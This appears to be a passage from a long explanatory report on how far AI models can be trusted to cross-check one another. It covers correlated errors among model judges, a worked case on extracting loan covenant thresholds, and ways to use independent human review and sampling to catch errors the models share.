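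An organisation with access to its models' internal activity could use that activity to decide which agreed claims a person should review. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to find false agreements among the claims that both probes had accepted. Of the 10% of claims it ranked as most suspicious, 31–48% were false agreements, compared with 5–18% of a random selection. The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar datasets. On familiar ones, a probe trained to tell true claims from false ones did better than the classifier, which is another reason to put accuracy before variety.

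Kohli found a similar pattern in written answers. On average, the error correlation was only about 0.05 higher for pairs of judges from the same family than for pairs from different families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93, partly because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

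Still, using a different model is better than asking the same one again. *LLMs as a Jury* measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families. Switching to another model in the same family therefore gave about three-quarters of the total reduction, and switching to a different family gave the rest.

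Some of the best evidence for using panels of models from different families comes from Amazon. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked models from seven families, each with three different prompts, to check claims about 12,726 products, such as whether a laptop stand is silver. Three families with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. All 21 judges together had an error correlation of 0.36, so they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Even so, their majority vote matched the final labels 95% of the time, and no single judge did better.

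That 95% is somewhat inflated, because experts reviewed only the 11% of cases where the majority disagreed with the original label. The other labels were accepted without routine review, but an expert audited 400 of them and overturned 12. None of the 12 came from the 100 audited cases on which all 21 judges had agreed. The true error rate for unanimous cases is therefore probably below about 3%, so unanimity was good evidence here despite the low effective number. The task was easier than finding a returns clause, since the judges only had to compare a short product description with a stated fact.

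The kitchen equipment company should prefer a checker from another model family if it is about as accurate as the alternatives. Because pairs of models vary so much in how often they make the same mistakes, the company should test candidates alongside its reporting agent on labelled contracts rather than choose by developer.

### Models that solve the problem themselves

AI cross-checks look much more promising when each model solves the problem without seeing the other models' answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Three models from other developers then solved the problem once each, and the procedure selected the candidate that agreed with the most of these three answers. Liu compared this with self-consistency, which picks the most common answer among one model's repeated samples.

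On 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, using the outside models' answers to choose among the candidates gave the right answer 56.7% of the time, against 36.7% for self-consistency. This was the highest possible score, because the remaining problems had no correct candidate. On 674 olympiad problems, the outside models' answers led to the right choice 72.6% of the time, against 65.4% for self-consistency. The gain on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, was only 2.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance. The outside models also did at least as well as four models trained specifically to grade solutions. A single model scoring the candidates usually did worse than self-consistency.

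Liu also measured how far to trust a unanimous answer when four models from different families answered directly.

| Problems | All four agreed | Unanimous answers that were right | All four gave the same wrong answer (share of all problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
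| GPQA (graduate science) | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions with up to ten options) | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

The MATH-500 result strongly supports this kind of check, because the four models agreed on most of the problems and were almost always right when they agreed. The perfect score on AIME covers only ten problems. Liu describes unanimous error as near zero on competition mathematics, but the rate of unanimous error was higher on the olympiad problems than on the science questions.

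The 3% for GPQA also understates the risk, because it is a share of all 198 problems. The panel was unanimous on only 26 of them, and six of those 26 answers (23%) were marked wrong. Even without the two grading mistakes, four were wrong. In one of those four, all the models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram. This resembles the $4 million error, in which several systems follow the same convention where it doesn't apply.

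### The shared-error floor

Liu derives a formula for the shared-error floor, the rate of unanimous wrong answers, in terms of four quantities: the models' average accuracy (a), their error correlation (ρ), the number of models (M), and the share of wrong answers that match the most common one (s).

floor = s^M × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)], where k = 1/ρ − 1

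The formula assumes that some problems are harder than others for every model. The first fraction is the chance that one model is wrong. The second is the chance that another model is wrong given that the first one was, and so on. Multiplying the fractions gives the chance that all M models are wrong, and s^M is the chance that they all give the popular wrong answer.

Suppose three models are each 90% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Then k is 1.5 and the fractions are 10%, 46% and 61%, so all three are wrong on 2.8% of problems. What happens next depends on s:

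| Kind of question | s | All three give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 28 in 1,000 |
| Half of wrong answers are the same | 0.5 | 3.5 in 1,000 |
| A tenth of wrong answers are the same | 0.1 | 0.03 in 1,000 |

The error correlation is identical in all three rows, but the floor differs by a factor of a thousand. Across seven benchmarks, the predicted floor was within 0.9 percentage points of the real one on average. Liu had to allow for several popular wrong answers instead of one to get this close on MMLU-Pro. The inputs still require a labelled sample, and Liu suggests using a few hundred problems.

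The formula is less reliable when it's rare for all the models to fail, because it estimates how often that happens from how often pairs of models fail together. On the olympiad problems, it predicted a floor of 2.2%, but the real figure was 4.0%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, which compared 67 models, found that another method of extrapolating from pairs underestimated how often every model failed on open-ended questions by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Liu's formula also assumes that no problem is certain to make every model fail, so its predicted floor keeps shrinking as the panel grows. If the agents share a bad input file, the actual floor stops shrinking at c, the share of errors they all inherit. A company with enough labelled cases should count the unanimous errors directly.

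### Why the results differ

Models failed on the same questions roughly as often in Kohli's study as in Liu's, even though Kohli's panel looks nearly useless and Liu's looks excellent. The error correlations were similar, at 0.39 for Kohli's panel and 0.47 for Liu's. By the usual formula, Liu's four models are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones.

Much of the difference comes from how many wrong answers are possible. Kohli's task had only two wrong labels per item, so models that got the same item wrong often gave the same answer. A mathematics problem has unlimited wrong answers, so models that get it wrong usually disagree, and the user can see that something is wrong. Liu's panel had the same problem as Kohli's on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro, where 30% of its unanimous answers were wrong.

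This only partly helps the sales check. A sales total could be almost any number, so two agents that make separate slips will almost never produce the same figure. But if both read the same faulty shipping file, both will get $50 million, and s will be close to 1 even though the question is open-ended. Asking each agent to quote the returns clause, instead of answering yes or no, has a similar weakness. Agents that invent a clause will probably invent different ones, but agents that overlook the real clause will all report that there is none.

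Multiple-choice tests can also make a group of models look better than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested models on the same GPQA questions in two formats. When the models had to write their own answers, there were some questions that all of them got wrong. When they could choose from a list of options, there were almost no such questions, probably because at least one of so many models will pick the right option by luck.

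Solving a problem from scratch may also work better than judging a proposed answer, since the judges in the Singapore study approved most of what they reviewed. Liu's experiment doesn't quite prove this, because it compared several outside models that solved the problem with one model that scored the candidates, changing both the number of models and the task. A fairer test would have had the same outside models score the candidates. Kohli's models also worked without a proposed answer and still shared many errors, while Amazon's models judged proposed facts and did well. Even so, hiding the reported figure from the checker takes little extra work. The reconciling agent could calculate sales from the contracts and delivery records before it receives the $50 million figure.

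The studies also use different baselines for their panels. Kohli compared the panel with its best member, which scored 84.2% to the panel's 77.7% on one set of sentences and roughly tied with it on another. Liu mainly compared the panel with repeated answers from one model, and acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the others are much weaker. A company needs a labelled sample to identify its most accurate checker, and can use the same sample to measure how many of the reporting agent's errors that checker repeats. If it has no such sample, a panel gives some protection against picking the worst model by accident.

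### Results for newer models

Most of the measured correlations describe models that companies have since replaced.

| Study | Task | Models tested include | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Forecasting events | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | Mathematics and science | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi-K2.5 | 0.47 |
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.39 |
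| Scarinci and colleagues | Facts about products | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large 3 | 0.36 |

A few tests include later models. Liu repeated the selection experiment with a panel that included Claude Opus 4.8 and got similar results. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions and ran a smaller check on three Claude models up to Opus 4.7. Models from different providers made the same confident errors more often than their individual error rates would explain.

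Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on a set of questions that included 305 multiple-choice ones. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, even though each question had three wrong options. A majority vote got 84.3% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, so the vote often missed a correct answer that some model had given. Errors in the answer key could explain some of the 87% agreement, because only one expert reviewed the questions in most areas of law.

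None of these studies measured shared errors in the Gemini 4 models or Claude Fable 5.2. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) measured their individual error rates and found that Gemini 4 Neon answered 3.0% of questions wrong, while Claude Fable 5.2 answered 5.9% wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.2% of questions. If Fable also missed every question that Neon missed, both would be wrong on 3.0%. The individual error rates are not enough to narrow this range.

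If the trend that Kim and Goel found continues, newer models will have fewer errors in common, but those will make up a larger fraction of each model's errors. Suppose two checkers' error rates each fall from 10% to 3%, while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Both are wrong on 18 questions in 1,000, down from 46, but the second checker repeats 61% of the first one's mistakes, up from 46%. The company would be right to trust the pair more than before, but to expect less benefit from adding the second checker.

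## A worked case: four models reading company loan terms

Most of the tests so far gave each model a complete question and counted its answer unchanged. A cross-check in an organisation usually also includes software that selects the pages a model reads, a prompt that sets the task, and rules for which answers to keep. Models that share these parts can all give the wrong result about a document that each of them read correctly. Gun, who proved that comparing outputs can't reveal a shared error, built a system like this to collect data for accounting research and measured what it missed.

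### The question and the pipeline

A company that borrows money usually has to accept conditions called covenants. Many of these set a threshold, a numerical limit on a measure of the company's finances. In one contract in the sample, the company's leverage ratio, which compares its debt with its earnings or assets, may not "exceed 4.00 to 1.00". If a company crosses the limit, its lenders gain new rights, often including the right to demand early repayment.

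Gun wanted to know whether each company's annual report, including any loan contract attached to it, stated at least one threshold. A reported ratio of 2.6 doesn't count, because it is a result and not a limit. The sample had 15,600 annual reports that American companies filed between 2000 and 2025, weighted to represent about 165,600. The pipeline had four steps:

1. Keyword rules selected passages that might contain loan terms, typically about 12% of a document's text.
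2. Four open-weight models read the same passages with the same prompt. They recorded each threshold they found, with a quotation to support it.
3. A program dropped any record whose quotation it couldn't find in the passage or whose threshold it couldn't read as a number. It also set aside thresholds that the model had tagged as belonging to something other than debt, such as a lease or a banking regulation.
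4. If at least one record survived, the model's answer for that report was yes.

The models were two versions of Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. All four gave the same answer for about 89% of reports. An organisation that sent only disagreements to a person would accept those shared answers without human review.

### Changing one shared rule

Gun first counted only the thresholds in the body of the annual report, then added those that the same models had already found in attached loan contracts. No model ran again, so only the counting rule changed. Each model's share of positive answers rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, from 20–22% to 23–25%. Disagreement between pairs of models changed by at most 0.3 points.

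The table shows why, using the pair whose disagreement rose most, the smaller Gemma model and Nemotron.

| What happened when attached contracts counted | Reports | Change in disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both models switched from no to yes | 384 | 0 |
| One model switched, which created a disagreement | 102 | +102 |
| One model switched, which ended a disagreement | 54 | −54 |

The rule changed at least one model's answer on 540 reports but added only 48 disagreements. On 310 reports, all four models switched from no to yes. Gun later ran two more models through the same pipeline, and all six switched on 270 of those 310 reports.

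Standard reliability statistics were no better as a warning. Cohen's kappa rose for every pair, while Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance agreement, fell for every pair. A researcher could have concluded that the models had become more consistent or less consistent, depending on which statistic they reported.

The rule also changed a publishable finding. The share of companies that disclosed a threshold rose by about 13 points between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025 when only the body of the report counted, but by less than 8 points when attached contracts counted too. Companies attached a loan contract to 22% of reports in the early period, compared with 10–12% later, and the early reports were less likely to state the threshold in the body. Part of the apparent growth in disclosure was therefore a change in where companies disclosed.

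Companies seem to have some choice about whether to disclose the limit. According to Deloitte's *4.14 Credit Agreement Covenants*, SEC staff often remind companies to "consider" disclosing it. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* (2024), for which researchers collected thresholds from company filings by hand, notes that such disclosure became more common over time, which supports the direction of the trend but not its size.

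### Reading the full documents

To check whether unanimous answers were right, Gun had two other models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read 420 full reports and their attached contracts. Gun drew these reports from separate groups, based on how the original four models had answered.

| Answers from the four models | Reports | Read in full | Threshold found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yes | 2,834 | 140 | 138 |
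| Mixed | 1,736 | 60 | 48 |
| All no, loan contract attached | 833 | 60 | 11 |
| All no, no loan contract attached | 9,458 | 120 | 5 |
| All no, keyword rules selected nothing | 739 | 40 | 0 |

A unanimous yes was almost always right. The readers found a threshold in 16 of the 220 unanimous negatives, or 7.3%, but this overstates the miss rate because Gun sampled reports with attached contracts more heavily. Scaling up each group separately gives about 153 misses (833 × 11/60) plus about 394 (9,458 × 5/120), for a total of 547 among 11,030 unanimous negatives, or 5.0%. Gun's own estimate, which also uses the sampling weights and adds 50 misses found in another test, is 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 9.2%. A Dawid–Skene model fitted to the same answers gave an estimated chance of a threshold in a unanimous negative below 1 in 10,000.

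The 5% error rate understates how often the pipeline missed a threshold, because most reports don't contain one. About 31% of reports state a threshold, and all four models missed it in 3.7% of all reports. So the pipeline missed about one in eight of the reports it was supposed to find, even if a yes from one model was enough to flag a report.

### Why all four missed the same thresholds

Gun traced each of the 16 misses to the step that lost it.

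| Cause | Misses |
|---|---|
| The prompt did not ask the models to record that kind of clause as a threshold | 8 |
| The keyword rules left out the passage | 5 |
| The limit was a formula, and the program counted only plain numbers | 2 |
| The program could not match the quotation to the text | 1 |

In the last case, a contract set a minimum interest coverage ratio of 2 to 1, and all four models found it. The sentence ran across a page break, and each model left the page number and running header out of its quotation. The program couldn't find the resulting text in the document, so it dropped all four records, and the correct readings counted as wrong answers.

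None of the 16 was a clause that the models missed despite being prompted for it and given the passage containing it. A fifth model from another developer would have received the same passages and prompt, and its answers would have gone through the same program. It couldn't have found a clause in a passage it never received, however capable it was.

Ten of the misses are arguably not errors, because the prompt and the number rule were narrower than Gun's question. If only plain maintenance tests count, meaning limits that the borrower must meet at every testing date, the estimated miss rate falls from about 5% to about 1%. The relevant figure depends on how the data is used. The 5% applies when a researcher writes that a company "disclosed no threshold", because that is the broader claim.

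Choosing different models can help when the shared error is in the models' own judgement. Gun also switched off the rule that set aside thresholds tagged as something other than debt, and this time disagreement did change, falling by 1.7 to 2.9 points. In 56 reports, all four models went from no to yes, and the full readers found a genuine loan threshold in every one. In most of these, all four models had mistaken a loan covenant for a banking regulation. The prompt's list of regulatory terms may have contributed, but Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, one of two models Gun added later, counted 41 of the 56 even with the rule on.

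In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) found a similar benefit in a system that turns loan covenants into formulas. When two separately trained models produce equivalent formulas, the system uses them without review, and an analyst sees only the disagreements. Two models with the same early training agreed on 132 of 143 covenants, but 19 of the agreed formulas differed from the reference version. Pairs from different families agreed on only 78–79% of covenants, but they answered at least 99.9% of the test questions about those covenants correctly, compared with 98.4% for the related pair.

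That 99.9% may be too high. Most of the 19 faulty formulas gave wrong results only for dates on or before the day a limit took effect, and the test questions didn't cover dates before a limit applied. The reference formulas also came from two AI models, and the researchers kept only covenants on which those two agreed. If both reference models made the same error as the models being tested, that error would have counted as a correct answer.

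### What AI readers can and cannot confirm

Gun's study has a related weakness, since its full readers were also AI models. They read whole documents and answered the research question directly, without the pipeline's rules, so they are good evidence about errors that those rules caused. But the finding that all 16 misses came from shared rules is partly a product of the method, because a clause that all six models overlooked would never have entered the list.

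Gun personally labelled 40 of the clauses that the readers had quoted, without seeing their verdicts. Of the 30 that had a settled answer, Gun agreed with the answer on 24, disagreed on two and was undecided on four. This tested whether the readers classified the quoted clauses correctly, but not whether they overlooked others. The true miss rate is above 5% if they did overlook some, and below 5% if both readers accepted clauses that don't qualify.

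A related test gives some idea of how fallible the readers are. Twelve smaller models and the Anthropic reader judged the passages selected from 500 documents. Gun then read the 11 documents on which all twelve models gave the same answer and the Anthropic reader gave a different one. The Anthropic reader was wrong on seven, the twelve models had all missed a covenant in two, and two were unclear.

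Planting known clauses is one way to test for omissions. In *From Prompt to Variable*, Gun (2026) used this method in a companion study of how annual reports describe economic shocks. Gun inserted passages from other reports into sections where four models had found no shock, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI both found all 17 qualifying passages. Some passages didn't fit the surrounding text, which may have made them easier to spot. None concerned loans, but the same method would work for covenants.

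Human readers would share fewer of the models' habits, but they make mistakes too. In the companion study, two experts judged whether 100 corrected quotations kept their original meaning, and they disagreed on 17. Two AI models given the same task agreed on 86, slightly more than the experts did, but on six of those 86 both experts had chosen a different answer. The task was much narrower than reading an annual report, so these rates are weak evidence of how accurate the full readings were. They do show that two models can agree as often as two experts and still share mistakes.

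A comparison with thresholds collected by people would be a better test. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* uses 18,217 covenants gathered from filings between 2000 and 2016. Even that dataset has a shared rule, because a text search determined which filings were read. The dataset could confirm thresholds that the models found or reveal some that they missed, but a threshold absent from both might still exist.

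### Steps to copy

The kitchen equipment company could start by changing the shared rules, prompts and files on its provenance map one at a time, keeping everything else fixed. It can test changes to rules that apply after the models have answered by using the stored answers, but changing what the models read requires a new run. If the company gave both its agents the contracts and told them to leave out stock that a contract allows distributors to return, both totals would fall from $50 million to $46 million, and the difference between them would stay at zero.

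For each change, the company should record how far the result moved and in how many cases all the checkers changed their answer together. These numbers can be large. In the companion study, the share of reports in which one model found a current or past economic shock ranged from 34% to 89%, depending on which sections and labels counted. Companies with a reported shock looked less likely to be in trouble with their lenders under the narrowest counting rules, and more likely under the broadest.

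The company can't tell from a large change in the result which version is right. Gun could choose between the two covenant counts because the research question explicitly included attached contracts. The company would similarly have to decide what counts as a sale, preferably before it sees the totals. A result that doesn't change may still be unreliable, because it may depend on a rule that nobody thought to list.

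It is also worth changing the model, and low agreement between models can be a useful warning. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, asked seven models to score the same earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. The average rank correlation between models was only 0.52, so comparing two of them would have revealed a problem.

The company also needs to check a sample of the cases on which every checker agrees. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, similarly warns against evaluating a new test by rechecking only the patients on whom it disagrees with an older one. In its example, two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, and both are wrong about seven of those 211. Correcting only the disagreements raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5% but leaves all seven errors in place. The FDA points out that even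 settling the disagreements with a coin flip would raise apparent agreement.

For the sales check, a lawyer could read a random sample of the contracts that both agents marked as final sales. Sampling separately from groups that might contain different errors, such as contracts with and without side letters, would let the company scale up the results as Gun did. The lawyer shouldn't know what the agents decided. ACEDS, an association for specialists in legal document review, notes that reviewers can be biased when they know that every document they are reading was originally marked irrelevant. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) proposes building blind assessments into the review. The company could do this by mixing in contracts that the agents marked as returnable or disagreed about.

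When the lawyer finds a missed returns clause, the company should identify which step missed it before correcting the figure. If a keyword rule skipped the page, it has probably skipped similar pages in other contracts, and the company can search for those directly.

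## Getting evidence that does not share the error

An external anchor is evidence that is obtained without the files, rules or models used to produce the report, and that arrives through a channel the reporting system doesn't control. For example, a lawyer who reads contracts without seeing the agents' answers provides an external anchor.

Evidence can easily meet one condition and miss the other. If the board buys the vendor's estimate directly, nobody at the company can alter it on the way, but the estimate still follows the company's announcements. An honest letter from a distributor does not depend on those announcements, but the reporting agent could alter it if the agent opens the post.

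An anchor can contain errors. A tired lawyer will misread some contracts, but if the lawyer's mistakes are mostly unrelated to the agents' mistakes, a large enough sample will still show that the agents are missing return clauses.

### Choosing an anchor

The kitchen equipment company has four practical options, which differ in cost and in the errors they can catch.

| Anchor | Main cost | Can catch | Can miss |
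|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation from the distributor | Little work, but weeks of waiting | Invented sales, wrong balances, side agreements | Anything the letter doesn't ask about |
| A person repeating the work from original records | Perhaps half an hour per contract | Misread clauses, wrong rules, faulty files | Missing documents, clauses that also confuse people |
| Planted errors with known answers | A few days to prepare, little to repeat | Weaknesses in the checkers | The actual error in this quarter's accounts |
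| A small fixed program | A few days to write, almost nothing per case | Wrong sums, duplicates, broken rules | Wrong inputs, wrong definitions |

Someone could also count the unsold ovens in the distributors' warehouses, a physical measurement that depends on no document or model.

Confirmation is probably the most cost-effective way to find the $4 million. A few large distributors likely hold the returnable stock, and each knows what it agreed to. But a distributor may want to please the company, even if the auditor follows the confirmation rules and asks about returns.

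Anyone who repeats the work should do it blind, like the lawyer in the sales check. The contracts should come from where the company or distributor first stored them, because a later copy could lack the side letter that matters.

Planting errors tests the checkers rather than the accounts. Suppose staff add return clauses to copies of 50 old contracts, run both agents on them, and find that both miss the same 12. The share of inherited errors, c, is then about 24%, so no number of passes from these agents could have a likelihood ratio much above 4. Staff have to add the clauses before either agent reads the contracts, and the result applies only to clauses like the planted ones. If the planted clauses are clear and the real ones are vague, the estimate of c will be too low.

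A small program is useful because someone can read all of it. Fifty lines of code that multiply quantities by prices and reject duplicate invoices will do the same thing every quarter, so a person only needs to check the code again when it changes. The program would still accept the $50 million, because every sum was right. If a person recorded the date when each distributor's right to return stock ends, the program could also exclude every sale still inside that period. The only remaining judgement would be whether the dates are correct.

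### How many cases a person has to check

Suppose a fraction p of the contracts that passed the cross-check are wrong, and a lawyer reads n of them at random. The probability that the lawyer sees no errors is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a lawyer finds no errors in a sample of 60 contracts, the error rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. With no errors in 300, it is below about 1%. Checking 300 contracts at half an hour each would take a lawyer about four working weeks. These limits rise quickly if the lawyer finds any errors.

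| Errors found | Upper limit, 60 cases | Upper limit, 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 8% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.1% |

The total number of contracts hardly affects these limits, so 300 cases are about as informative for 2 million contracts as for 20,000. Finding no errors in a small sample can be weaker evidence than it seems. In the study of loan terms, the full readers found no thresholds in 40 reports where the keyword rules had selected nothing, but this only puts the miss rate for that group below about 7.5%.

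The rule assumes that the lawyer recognises every error. If the lawyer misses one faulty contract in five, a clean sample of 60 supports a limit of about 6% instead of 5%. The rule also assumes random selection, so a company learns very little if it lets the reporting agent choose the 60 contracts.

A low error rate can still mean a large dollar error. If 5 of the company's 2,000 contracts contain the missed clauses, the error rate is only 0.25%, and a lawyer would need to read about 900 contracts for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five. Auditors address this with monetary unit sampling, which selects dollars instead of contracts. Each dollar of the reported $50 million has the same chance of selection, and the lawyer reads the contract behind each selected dollar. Since $4 million is 8% of the total, 36 selections are enough for a 95% chance of finding some of it (0.92^36 is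 about 0.05).

But sampling reported sales can't reveal sales missing from the report. To find those, the lawyer would have to start from a list the company didn't make, such as the distributors' purchase records, and check that each purchase appears in the accounts.

### Using a small human sample to correct a large AI one

A company that has paid a lawyer to read 200 contracts doesn't have to throw away the AI's answers on the other 1,800. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, in *Prediction-powered inference* (2023), describe a way to combine the two. The lawyer's sample measures how far off the AI is on average, and the company adds that correction to the AI's overall result:

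estimate = AI's average over the large set + average of (human answer − AI answer) in the human sample

Suppose the company wants to know how many contracts allow returns.

| | AI says returnable | Lawyer says returnable |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 contracts | 200 (10%) | Not read |
| Random sample of 200 | 24 (12%) | 32 (16%) |

In the sample, the lawyer found nine returnable contracts that the AI had missed and rejected one that it had wrongly marked as returnable. The lawyer judged 16% of the sample returnable and the AI marked 12%, so the correction is 4 percentage points. Adding this to the 10% that the AI marked among all contracts gives an estimate of 14%, or 280 contracts. The lawyer's sample alone would have given 16%. But the AI marked a larger share of the sample than of all contracts, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more returnable contracts than usual. The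 method corrects for this and narrows the 95% margin of error from about 5 points to about 3.

The method is valid however bad the AI system is, because the correction comes from the human answers and not from a second model. An error that ten AI checkers share would appear in the correction as clearly as an error that only one makes. A poor AI system makes the correction noisier, so the company saves less human work.

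Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on data where they already knew the answers. With AI predictions, they needed 189 human-labelled images instead of 449 to show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms. The method reduced the number of labels needed from 799 to 316 for a question about proteins, but only from 900 to 764 for one about gene activity. When they treated the AI's predictions as real measurements, the confidence interval missed the true value in every example.

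The correction applies only to the total. The company would know that the AI had probably missed about 80 returnable contracts on balance, but someone would still have to find them. The sample the lawyer reads must also be representative of the contracts being counted. If it comes from last year's contracts and the distributors have since moved to a new template, the correction may be wrong, although some versions of the method adjust for some changes of this kind.

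### When the judge is no better than the system it judges

The board may also want to measure how often the reporting agent is right by having a second AI model judge its answers. The same correction works here, but it saves fewer human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, AI verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed, no matter how many verdicts are collected.

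The saving depends on r, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones:

human labels are worth at most 1 / (1 − r²) times as many

When the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system, r² can't exceed 0.5, which gives the factor of two. Suppose the reporting agent gets 900 of 1,000 contracts right, and the judge's verdicts are also right 900 times. At best, the judge flags all 100 of the agent's errors and wrongly flags 100 good answers. Half of its flags are then false, r² is 0.44, and each human label is worth at most 1.8 labels used without the judge. At worst, the judge approves everything, so it is still right 900 times but its verdicts don't help identify the agent's errors.

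Both judges are 90% accurate. Dorner and colleagues show more generally that a high agreement rate does not guarantee an unbiased result or any saving. A judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time, as judges on one well-known test did, could overstate or understate a system's success rate by up to 15 points.

In the paper's experiments on exam questions and chatbot conversations, the saving was often well below a factor of two. The main exception was strong models judging a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little. These models are old now, but the limit is a mathematical result, so it also applies when a new model judges an equally capable one.

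The saving depends on how many mistakes the judge makes relative to the number of errors it is supposed to count. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the system could in principle make each human label worth up to eight labels. This is why the saving was larger in the contract example, where the AI made 10 mistakes in the sample while counting 32 returnable contracts. A company can sometimes create this advantage by making the judge's job easier than the agent's. If the reporting agent has to quote the clause it relied on, the judge only has to compare one sentence with the contract, though this won't reveal clauses that the agent overlooked.

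### Anchors that AI has already touched

Everything so far assumes that the human answers are independent of the AI's. An anchor is contaminated when its errors correlate with the errors it should expose. This can happen when a reviewer uses an AI tool or when a model drafts the reference answers.

Suppose the lawyer in the contract example first asks an AI assistant to summarise each contract, and the assistant tends to make the same mistakes as the reporting agent. Of the nine returnable contracts that the reporting agent missed, the lawyer now misses six as well. The lawyer finds 26 returnable contracts in the sample instead of 32, so the correction shrinks from 4 points to 1 and the estimate falls from 14% to 11%. The margin of error also falls, from 3 points to about 2, because the lawyer and the reporting agent now disagree less often. This makes the wrong estimate look more precise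 than the right one.

Contaminated answers are easy to accept because human answers are expensive. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested AI judges on 54 collections of code. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model adjusted to match those experts scored the other 39. Most of the test therefore measured agreement with a model. The paper calls this "a real weakness", but the agreement figures alone don't reveal it.

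A contaminated anchor can also make an improvement look like a mistake. AI judges often prefer longer answers, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a way to remove this preference. It helped on a dataset with human reference answers where length was irrelevant. On a dataset ranked by GPT-4, it made the judge look worse, and the share of the two best answers that the judge found fell from 58% to 52%. One explanation is that GPT-4 also rewards length, so the correction moved the judge away from a preference they shared. But the correction also hurt on a set of human-scored summaries, where longer summaries did score higher. The GPT-4 rankings therefore can't be used to tell whether length was a bias or a sign of quality.

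A contaminated anchor can hide what the AI judges have in common, but random noise in an anchor has the opposite effect. Afrin and Shihab show that such noise looks like an error that all the judges share. If a lawyer carelessly marks a contract as final when it isn't, every judge that got it right appears to have made the same mistake, so the judges look more alike than they are.

The proposed remedy for noise is to use two anchors. The company measures the judges' errors once against each anchor and keeps only the errors that appear in both measurements, which removes mistakes that only one anchor makes. This works best when the anchors use different mechanisms, such as an exact program and a separate judge, rather than two closely related language models.

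### Estimating how contaminated an anchor is

*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) goes further by trying to measure contamination without assuming that any anchor is clean. The method needs at least two judges and two anchors, all scoring the same items. Like Gun's proof, it splits each judge's score into the truth (here, the item's true quality), a common error and an individual error. Each anchor's score contains the true quality, an unknown amount of the judges' common error, and an error of its own.

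The estimate uses covariances, which measure how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. Let K be the covariance between two judges, P the covariance between the two anchors, and M1 and M2 the covariances between the judges and each anchor. Then

variance of true quality = (K × P − M1 × M2) / (K + P − M1 − M2)

Suppose K is 1.8, P is 1.0, M1 is 1.0 and M2 is 1.4. The variance of true quality is (1.8 − 1.4) / (2.8 − 2.4) = 1.0, and the judges' common error accounts for the remaining 0.8 of K. Each anchor's covariance with that error is its M minus 1.0. This is 0 for the first anchor, so it does not share the judges' error, and 0.4 for the second. If the second anchor's scores have a total variance of 1.8, its own errors have a variance of 0.8, and their correlation with the common error is 0.4 / √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.5.

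Assuming that one anchor is clean is riskier. In Sunkavalli's simulations, a method that made this assumption was correct when the assumption was true. But when the trusted anchor had a contamination of 0.6, the method reported no contamination in the other anchor, whose true contamination was 0.5.

The new method has strict conditions, and neither of the real panels that Sunkavalli tried met them. The common error and the true quality must affect every judge equally, in which case every pair of judges should have the same covariance. A preliminary test checks whether the covariances are equal. A panel of three people who had rated 431 stories failed it, with unevenness of 0.589 against a limit of 0.247. A panel of six AI models from six providers, which judged 499 answers to mathematics and science questions, also failed, with 0.175 against a limit of 0.064.

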